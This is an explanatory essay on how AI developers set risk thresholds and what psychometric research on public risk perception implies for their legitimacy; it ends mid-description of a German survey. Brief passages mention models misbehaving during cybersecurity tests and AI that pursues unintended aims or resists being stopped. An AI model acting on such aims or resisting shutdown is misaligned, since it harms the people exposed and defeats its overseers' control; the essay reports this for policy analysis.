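# Public risk perception and the legitimacy of AI developers' risk thresholds

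## What are AI risk thresholds, and why would public perception matter to them?

A company that releases a powerful AI model accepts some risk that the model will contribute to large-scale harm, even if no one at the company has quantified that risk. An AI risk threshold sets the probability and severity of harm above which the company may not go ahead without further safety measures. For example, by deploying a system, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Most of the people who would bear that extra risk have no part in the decision.

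Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made several such decisions in 2026. In June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its announcement of two new models, that "releasing a model this capable comes with risks". When it released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". It had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Readers cannot tell from the word "low" alone whether the company means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that the company's safety and security measures could keep up with the pace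 of development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of one person, but many people find one much worse than the other. Psychologists have studied why since the 1970s, largely by asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as how dreaded or familiar they are. A limit based only on expected deaths ignores these judgments, but one that allows large accidents only at a much lower probability than small ones can reflect some of them.

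### Four kinds of threshold

In AI policy, a threshold is a point set in advance beyond which a developer must either do more to make a model safe or stop. The four main kinds differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can forecast this amount before training begins, which makes it convenient for regulators. But it predicts danger poorly, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

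A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. For instance, a developer might decide not to release a model that can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon unless specified safeguards are in place. Developers mostly use this kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, explains why for biological risks in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It says that capabilities are a less direct measure than risk itself, but are easier to measure and a better proxy for risk than compute.

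A capability threshold does not account for conditions outside the model. The same model is more dangerous in a world with many capable terrorists and weak defences. A risk threshold covers those conditions too, because it refers to the harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest that one could require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation already uses a risk threshold with specific numbers. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

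Finally, a red line is a capability that a developer must not allow a model to have, whatever safeguards are in place. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave this definition to the experts they questioned for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. A ban on building any model that can copy itself onto other computers without human approval would be a red line. If the rule allowed such a model inside a sufficiently secure facility, it would be a capability threshold.

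Different documents use the same terms for different things. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, has used "red lines" for points at which AI development becomes too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". These are capability thresholds under the definition above. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used "risk thresholds" in 2023 for limits on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that bases its "risk thresholds" on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum calls limits based on threat scenarios "outcome-based thresholds". None of these limits gives a probability of harm.

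Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first choose a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which maps the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its AI models against it. Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect approach because current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. Without a risk threshold, however, a company has no principled way to explain why it chose that capability threshold.

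### The Seoul commitments

Thresholds became an international matter at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On its opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies joined later.

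The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework would set out the thresholds at which such risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised to explain how it had chosen those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies could define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors.

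The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets the companies decide which risks are deemed intolerable, though they should take "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". In a separate clause, the companies commit to explaining "how, if at all," external actors, such as governments, academics, civil society and the public, take part in assessing the risks and judging whether the framework is adequate. A company could satisfy that clause by stating that it does not involve the public.

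At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union also declared, in a ministerial statement, that they intended to identify their own thresholds for severe risk. By January 2026, nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Meanwhile, the companies had gone ahead with their frameworks, most of which rely on capability thresholds. Some campaigners want firmer limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories from many countries ask for clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone would find unacceptable.

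### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk managers in other fields separate two parts of a decision about a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. In "risk analysis", an organisation works out how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In "risk evaluation", it compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it chose at the start. The analysis is technical and evidence can show it to be wrong, whereas the choice of criteria is a value judgment.

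Suppose two people agree that releasing a certain model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. One would release it because it would also speed up medical research, while the other would not because the people who might die have not agreed to the risk. Further tests of the model would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the size of the risk.

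Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in this judgment: how to weigh possible harms against benefits, how much the cost of extra safety measures should count, and, when estimates are uncertain, whether to set a cautious limit that will hold back some safe models or a lenient one that will let through some unsafe ones. These trade-offs raise questions about the value of a human life and what we owe to future generations. Philosophers and electorates have never agreed on the answers, but companies answer implicitly every time they release a model.

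The case for considering public perception is clearest here, because what people think of a risk is at least relevant to how much of it they should have to live with. Regulators in other industries already draw on public preferences, though often indirectly. Some have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Others have copied a limit from another industry or, more rarely, carried out a full cost-benefit analysis. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to consult the public, or panels drawn from several interested groups, when setting the criteria.

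Estimating the risk is difficult even as a technical matter. There are few past incidents from which to calculate a rate, so estimates rely heavily on risk models and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. For a danger that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, analysts usually want to know how much risk the model adds. The answer depends on whether they compare it with a world without AI or with one in which competitors' models are already available, and that choice is open to dispute.

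A company that fixes its risk limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but it then has a reason to underestimate the risk. Where evidence is thin, it can lower its estimate considerably without anyone being able to prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to bring in outside assessors.

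Public perception sometimes matters to the estimate too. Analysts must first decide which harms to count, and people outside the company may care about harms that its engineers have left out. Ziosi and colleagues point to evidence that involving affected groups leads to a fairer statement of the problem, although methods for doing so remain limited or little used. People's beliefs can also change how much damage an event does. If residents distrust official warnings during an attack on the water supply, more of them will drink the water, and an estimate of deaths based on full compliance will be too low. Still, the public is not a good source on every technical point, since an opinion poll cannot establish whether a model can help someone build a pathogen.

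### Two senses of legitimacy

If part of the decision is a value judgment, it matters who makes that judgment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made such a judgment in October 2026 when he said that the world should "accept bounded risks" in exchange for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). This is incomplete as a rule for releasing models because it does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before a release counts as accepting that risk. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice".

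Austin's objection concerns normative legitimacy, that is, whether a person or body has the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. Perceived legitimacy is whether the people affected believe that it has that right. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a man in a reflective vest stands at the entrance to a free public car park and charges each driver five pounds. The drivers pay because they take him for an attendant, so he has perceived legitimacy but no right to the money. If the council started charging and sent a real attendant in ordinary clothes, drivers might well refuse to pay him, even though he had the right to charge them.

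Different evidence bears on each. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy if it includes the right question. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Those figures suggest that many people are unhappy with current arrangements. They do not directly measure whether people think a company has the right to set its own limit, since someone can favour federal regulation and still think companies should set their own limits within it.

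Normative legitimacy needs an argument about what gives anyone the right to expose others to danger, and no survey can settle it. Koessler and colleagues take a position on it when they call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". In 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts, drawn from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and from AI researchers outside it. The participants generally held that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Their answers are informed opinions about who ought to decide, but provide little evidence of what the wider public believes.

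## Why do people judge some risks to be worse than others?

Regulators who base a limit on the risks people already run, such as those of driving, are using a method that Chauncey Starr made famous. Starr used accident records and economic data, rather than asking people, to study how much safety society was willing to pay for. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, his 1969 paper, argued that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. If so, the risks people bear today from long-established technologies show roughly what they accept. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences.

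### What accident records reveal

Starr estimated the risk of death from several activities and put a dollar value on the yearly benefit of each. He then sorted the activities by how much choice people had about taking the risk, and plotted risk against benefit. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. By the time almost everyone in the United States travelled by car, the risk of driving had settled just below the risk from disease.

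Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different curves. In the best fit for voluntary activities, the accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. Starr's involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Classing aviation as involuntary is debatable, since most passengers choose to fly. Starr had also assigned natural hazards no benefit, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, the accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. With these fits, doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by about 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves cross, so no single number such as 1,000 describes the gap between them.

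Some of the evidence for the third power came from miners, whose wages rose with their accident rates. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for the work and only a little for the danger. When they subtracted two dollars an hour for the work, the relationship became nearly a straight line. Starr's figure for the benefit of electricity also depended heavily on his assumptions. He put it at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without electricity. The output of the American electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 per person.

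Starr presented his results with caveats and called the results "interesting points", but other writers came to cite them almost as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen concluded that no such simple law was likely to exist. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a great deal to whether people accept it, but they rejected the idea that Starr's data could show how much.

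Better accident data would still not show how much risk people accept. People act on what they believe about a risk, and those beliefs can be wrong. If drivers think they are safer than they are, we cannot infer from the death rate on the roads what rate they would knowingly accept. People may also live with a risk without accepting it. A family may stay beside a chemical plant because it cannot afford to move, and its exposure looks the same in the statistics as that of a neighbour who does not mind the plant.

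Changes in behavior that seem to reflect risk may also have other causes. Starr noticed that more people took up driving as it became safer, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while participation in driving grew about sevenfold. Perhaps more people drove because more people could afford a car. A method built on trial and error also needs a record of past errors, which a new technology does not have.

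### Asking people directly

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly what they thought about risks. Such answers are called expressed preferences. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, using almost the same instructions.

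Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, vaccinations, surgery, smoking, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only the risk of dying from each one, and others judged only its benefit to society. They ranked the 30, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial as the lowest.

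All participants then said whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if more safety would not be worth its cost. Participants who thought a risk was too high also said how many times safer the activity would need to be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by that number to get the acceptable level. In 2013, for example, the participants who judged risks gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, which makes the acceptable level 6.3.

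About half of the judgments in 1978 were that an activity should be safer. Another 40% were that its risk was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. These answers count against Starr's starting point. If society had already found acceptable balances by trial and error, far fewer people should have wanted changes. The participants did agree with him that benefits matter. They tended to allow a higher level of risk where they saw a larger benefit, though the correlations were modest: 0.42 among those who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.)

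That link had disappeared by 2013. Participants also called 66% of the present risks acceptable and only 26% too high. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the activities had become safer, although the League members may also have been stricter to begin with. The order in which people ranked the activities hardly changed. The two risk rankings correlated at 0.83 and the two benefit rankings at 0.91. Both samples were small, but they suggest that people's sense of which activities are most dangerous is more stable than their sense of how much danger is acceptable. A limit based on public opinion would depend on the less stable judgment.

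### From nine ratings to two factors

To learn what lay behind the rankings, Fischhoff and his colleagues also had each participant rate all 30 activities on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered how voluntary the risk is, how soon death follows, how well the exposed people understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, and how new the risk is. They also covered how likely a mishap is to be fatal, whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it, and its catastrophic potential, or capacity to kill many people in one event. This approach, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the patterns behind their judgments, is called the psychometric paradigm.

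Many of the nine ratings are correlated. For instance, people tend to rate the risks they take voluntarily as controllable. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the nine scales with a few underlying dimensions.

A researcher averages the participants' answers to make a table with a row for each of the 30 activities and a column for each of the nine scales, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. In 2013, activities that people dreaded more also tended to have deadlier mishaps (a correlation of 0.75), and newer risks tended to be less well understood by the people exposed to them (0.86).

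A computer then rescales the columns so that each has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 9. It looks for the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of that total as possible. This sum is factor 1. Factor 2 is the weighted sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, on condition that it has no correlation with factor 1. (Statisticians call this version principal components analysis.)

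A scale's "loading" on a factor is its correlation with that factor. The sum of the nine squared loadings on a factor is the variance that the factor accounts for. For factor 1 in 2013, the sum is 4.23 out of 9, or 47%. Factor 2 accounts for another 37%, so two numbers for each activity preserve 84% of the variance in the nine average ratings.

The computer does not name the factors. Researchers look at which scales load heavily on each one and choose a label. These are the loadings that Fox-Glassman and Weber give for both years:

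| What a high score means | 1978, factor 1 | 1978, factor 2 | 2013, factor 1 | 2013, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Death is delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
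| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the 2013 results, factor 1, which researchers call unknown risk, combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. Factor 2, which they call dread, combines fear, lack of control, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential. The factors were less distinct in the 1978 results, where dread and catastrophic potential loaded slightly more heavily on factor 1 than on factor 2. Fischhoff and his colleagues named those factors "technological risk" and "severity". The labels "unknown risk" and "dread" come from later studies, in which the ratings separated more clearly.

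Starr considered voluntariness important, but in 1978 it had almost no correlation with how risky people thought an activity was (0.08). People might still have demanded more safety from involuntary activities, since how large a risk seems and how much of it people will accept are different questions.

In 2013 the factors explained 60% of the variance in perceived risk across the 30 activities, but only 21% of the variance in acceptable risk. Participants saw more dreaded activities as riskier, but dread had no clear effect on the level of risk they found acceptable. Perhaps surprisingly, they saw activities that rated higher on unknown risk, meaning less familiar and less understood, as less risky. The choice of activities probably explains some of this. Smoking, handguns and firefighting are old, well understood and deadly, whereas the less familiar items included food colouring and preservatives.

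### Nuclear power and what an accident signals

Once each activity has a score on both factors, researchers can plot it on a map with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Slovic published the best-known version in *Perception of Risk* in 1987. Nuclear power is far out in the corner where both are high.

Nuclear power's place there reflects unusually bad ratings. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared three lay groups (League of Women Voters members, students and Active Club members) with experts on risk. Lay people rated nuclear power at or near the undesirable extreme on nearly every scale. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities, while the Active Club ranked it eighth.

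The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts' judgments of risk closely followed the estimated number of deaths per year and were unrelated to the nine characteristics. Lay judgments followed annual deaths only moderately, partly because lay people were thinking about the worst case. When asked to suppose that the next year was disastrous for nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

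An official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths and the odds against it at about two million to one in a given year. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because "prompt" leaves out people who would die of cancer years later. Even so, the gap is large, and it shows that lay people and experts disagreed about what could happen, not only about values. The researchers could predict the risk judgments of League members and students almost perfectly from those people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, together with dread and lethality.

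A risk's position on the map can change. By 2013 nuclear power had fallen to tenth out of 30 on unknown risk, presumably because people had lived with it for another 35 years, but it still had the highest dread rating.

Slovic used the map to explain why some accidents cause far more alarm than one would expect from their death tolls. A train crash that kills many people may change little outside the families affected, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no known immediate deaths, but it set off years of public opposition and costly regulation because people took it as a sign that worse accidents could follow. Slovic called this an accident's signal value and argued that it is greatest for hazards high in dread and unknown risk.

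Some of this reaction is sound reasoning. Suppose people are 90% sure that a new kind of plant has a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year, but think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 10. If an accident happens in the first year, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the plant is the dangerous kind from 10% to about 92%, and the expected chance of an accident in the next year from about 1% to about 9%. One more train crash would barely change an estimate based on a century of records. Counting accidents gives the two events equal weight, although the plant accident is much stronger evidence about future risk. The calculation does not show that every alarmed reaction is proportionate.

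### Why people who see benefits tend to see less risk

Many people judge an activity to be less risky when they think its benefits are greater. They tend to see vaccines and antibiotics as high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes as the opposite. In reality, one would expect risk and benefit to rise together, if anything, because activities with large benefits can be safe or dangerous, but governments tend to ban very dangerous activities with little benefit.

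Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that people's judgments of risk and benefit both come from the same feeling, or "affect", psychologists' term for a sense that something is good or bad. On this account, a person asked about the risk of nuclear power starts from how they feel about nuclear power in general. If they like it, they say the risk is low and the benefit high, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Earlier work by Alhakami and Slovic had already linked the pattern to how much people liked a technology. But another explanation was possible, because people might have been weighing the pros against the cons and reporting the balance whichever question they were asked.

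To separate the two explanations, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left less opportunity for weighing. For each item, they then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across the students. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. When they instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it) and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test.

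In their other experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read short texts that discussed only risks or only benefits, and then gave their ratings again. Information about one changed the students' judgment of the other. For example, students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text did not claim any benefit.

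Results varied considerably around the averages. Only half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. Where they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text worked as predicted:

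| What participants read | Predicted effect | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Lower benefit | Benefit −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Higher benefit | Benefit +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Lower risk | Risk −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Higher risk | Risk −0.14 |

People who learned that a technology was not very useful did not think it more dangerous as a result. There were signs of the same exception in the original experiment, for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that weak benefits may not arouse much feeling. Another possible explanation is that people know a useless and dangerous technology would probably not be on the market.

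The replication is strong evidence that information about a technology's risks can change how beneficial people think it is, and that praise for its benefits can lead them to judge it less risky. It does not show that feelings cause these changes. Neither experiment measured how participants felt about the three technologies, and Efendic and colleagues say that more deliberate inference could produce the same results. For example, a reader who hears that federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant might reasonably infer that the government thinks nuclear power's benefits justify the effort.

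Whatever its mechanism, this effect complicates any attempt to ask the public how much risk a benefit is worth. Pollsters who describe the benefits first may get lower estimates of the danger, even if they say nothing about safety. The League members' ratings of risk and benefit in 1978 showed little relationship, possibly because nobody had to rate both.

### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, became the best-known critic of the psychometric paradigm. He objected that its high percentages of explained variance come from averaged data. Averaging many people's answers before the analysis removes most of the disagreement between them, so the factors seem to explain far more about how an individual judges risk than they do.

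Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase the share of variance that a shared opinion explains. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a shared opinion, with a variance of 1 across hazards, and a personal deviation, with a variance of 4. The shared opinion then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in one person's ratings. Averaging the same ratings over 75 people divides the variance of the personal part by 75, so the shared opinion accounts for 1/(1 + 4/75), or about 95%, of the variance in the averages.

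In Finucane and colleagues' experiment, students' average ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.62 without time pressure and with two extreme items left out. Individual students' correlations averaged only −0.33. Squaring these figures gives the share of variance that risk and benefit have in common, which is 38% for the average ratings and 11% for a student with the typical correlation.

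People also disagree substantially about the characteristics that make up the factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and found only 0.28 for dread and 0.24 for control. They acknowledge that averaging probably exaggerates how consistent people's judgments are.

Averages are the right data for questions such as why the public as a whole worries more about nuclear power than about X-rays. The patterns also appear in individuals' ratings. In the same experiment, 22 of the 26 students without time pressure showed a negative correlation between risk and benefit in their own ratings, though it was weaker than the correlation in the averages. But the factors are much worse at explaining why one person fears nuclear power and their neighbour does not, and a risk limit applies to both of them.

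Even with individual data, some of the ratings would come close to repeating the question of how risky people think something is. Someone who says they dread radioactive waste has nearly said that they think it is risky. A high correlation between dread and perceived risk is therefore not very surprising, and it does not show which causes the other.

### The map with 1,004 risks

We can't learn much about risk in general from a map of only thirty activities, as the odd result for unknown risk suggests. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, built a much larger collection, the Basel Risk Norms. They began with more than 10,000 nouns and verbs and used human votes and a computer measure of similarity in meaning to pick out 1,004 possible sources of risk. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe these were, and another of 2,360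 rated them on the nine traditional characteristics.

Two components again explained most of the variance in the nine average ratings, almost 80%. But the first was much more important, with a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, while the second explained only slightly more variance than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component included dread and fatality, as the older research would predict. It also included some of what should have belonged to unknown risk. Whether a risk was new and whether exposed people knew about it were related at least as strongly to the first component as to the second. Dread therefore holds up much better across a larger set of hazards than the two-factor map does. Hussain and colleagues conclude that dividing risk perception into dread and unknown risk may be too simple.

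Together, the nine characteristics predicted average risk ratings well. A statistical model that used all of them explained 81.8% of the variance in ratings for items that were not used to fit it. Hussain and colleagues compared it with models that used no ratings of the characteristics. These models instead used "embeddings", long lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. A computer derives them from how people use the word in text or from the words that come to mind when they hear it. The best combination of text and word associations explained about as much of the variance, 79.4%.

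Adding the word associations to the nine characteristics raised the figure to 91.0%, so the traditional questions miss something related to emotional tone and to how common or familiar a word is. Psychologists chose the nine scales in the 1970s because they seemed likely to matter, and factor analysis can only find patterns among the qualities people were asked to rate.

Sjöberg's objection also applies here, because Hussain and colleagues predicted average ratings and did not look at differences between groups or individuals. Participants also judged single words or pairs of words without context. "Artificial intelligence" was one of the 1,004 items, and they finished rating it on 10 October 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

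## Which features of a feared risk does AI have?

The people who rated "artificial intelligence" for the Basel Risk Norms in 2022 had to decide for themselves what danger the words meant. One participant might have pictured a voice assistant that gives bad advice, and another a machine that takes over the world. Hussain and colleagues collected ratings of AI on all nine characteristics, but they analysed the pattern across all 1,004 items and did not discuss AI's place in it. An average for AI would be hard to interpret anyway. An average of 4 on a seven-point scale from voluntary to involuntary could mean that most people placed AI in the middle, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7 because they had different risks in mind.

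Two examples show how different those risks can be. In the first, a woman asks a chatbot about her chest pain. It tells her that it is probably heartburn, so she does not see a doctor, and she might die of a heart attack. In the second, terrorists use an AI model to help them make a virus, and a man who has never used AI might die in the resulting epidemic.

### Nine characteristics and two risks

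Some of the placements below follow directly from the details of the two stories, and others are inferences. None comes from a survey in which people rated the two risks on the nine scales.

| Characteristic | Bad advice from a chatbot one chose to use | Epidemic caused with a model one never used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Mostly voluntary | Involuntary | Follows from the stories |
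| Personal control | Considerable | Very little | Inferred |
| Catastrophic potential | Kills one person at a time | Kills many people in one event | Follows from the stories |
| Fatality | Usually not fatal | Often fatal | Inferred |
| Known to those exposed | Partly | Hardly at all | Inferred |
| Known to science | Partly | Poorly | Inferred |
| Newness | New but increasingly familiar | New | Inferred |
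| Delay before death | Varies | Varies | Inferred |
| Dread | Probably low | Probably high | Inferred, with some related survey data |

The two risks differ sharply in how voluntary they are. The woman could have telephoned a doctor instead, whereas the man cannot avoid the epidemic by avoiding AI. Her choice would be less free if her clinic had replaced its telephone line with a chatbot, but she would at least know that she was using one. She could also catch the virus, and she did not choose that risk, because giving up her chatbot would not protect her. Using AI is therefore poor evidence that someone has accepted the risk of a catastrophe.

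Control differs almost as much. The woman can ask a second question, check the answer elsewhere or stop using the chatbot. The man can stay at home during the epidemic and vote for politicians who promise stricter rules, but neither gives him much control over whether it happens. On the classic scale, "control" means control by the exposed individual, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI usually mean that no human will be able to stop it. If a terrorist were operating the model, the man would be helpless even if it obeyed its operator perfectly.

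Bad advice from a chatbot has less catastrophic potential than the epidemic. A popular chatbot could give the same bad advice to thousands of people, but any deaths would be scattered over many months and places, like deaths on the roads, while the epidemic would kill large numbers of people in one event. Bad advice is also less likely to be fatal, since most wrong answers from a chatbot do no serious harm.

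The characteristics that made up "unknown risk" in older studies distinguish the two risks less clearly. The woman may have seen a warning that chatbots make mistakes, but she cannot tell which answers are wrong. The man may never have heard of the model. Researchers can ask a chatbot thousands of medical questions and count the dangerous answers, but they cannot count AI catastrophes this way. Both risks are new, but chatbots are becoming familiar, as nuclear power did between 1978 and 2013. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so people can be familiar with it only from fiction and forecasts.

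How delayed the harm is depends on when one starts counting. The man might die within days of infection but years after the company released the model. A heart attack could kill the woman the same evening, while bad diet advice might take decades to do any harm.

The facts about a risk don't show how much people dread it. Many people feel calm about driving, which kills far more people than some of the things they dread. An epidemic probably arouses more dread than a chatbot, because it is involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly, and earlier studies linked those qualities to dread. Researchers would have to ask people to be sure.

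On Slovic's map, bad advice from a chatbot would probably score fairly low on dread and in the middle on unknown risk. The epidemic would lie near nuclear power, scoring high on both. Researchers have also repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* Both risks would score high on this factor, because a great many people use chatbots and an epidemic could reach almost anyone.

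The epidemic's position does not depend much on AI, because a virus that escaped from an ordinary laboratory would get similar ratings on most of the nine scales. This is a reason to take the older research on other hazards seriously. That research may be a worse guide to catastrophes in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, because none of the nine scales measures whether a hazard can make plans or resist attempts to stop it.

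A risk's place on the map also doesn't show how probable it is. People might dread the epidemic equally whether its chance was one in 100 or one in a billion, but a company setting a risk threshold has to distinguish between those cases.

### 71 things AI might do

Public opinion researchers often study AI one field at a time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and compared attitudes across fields such as healthcare, education, security and self-driving vehicles. Results can differ between studies because of their questions or participants as well as the uses of AI they cover, so a single survey of many uses helps.

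Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or be in ten years, from helping with everyday tasks to destroying humanity (*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024; journal version 2025). The sample resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region. The same researchers also put the scenarios to 119 academics with some knowledge of AI, mostly in Germany, and compared the two groups' answers (*Misalignments in AI Perception*, 2024; published as *Charting the AI perception gap*, 2026).

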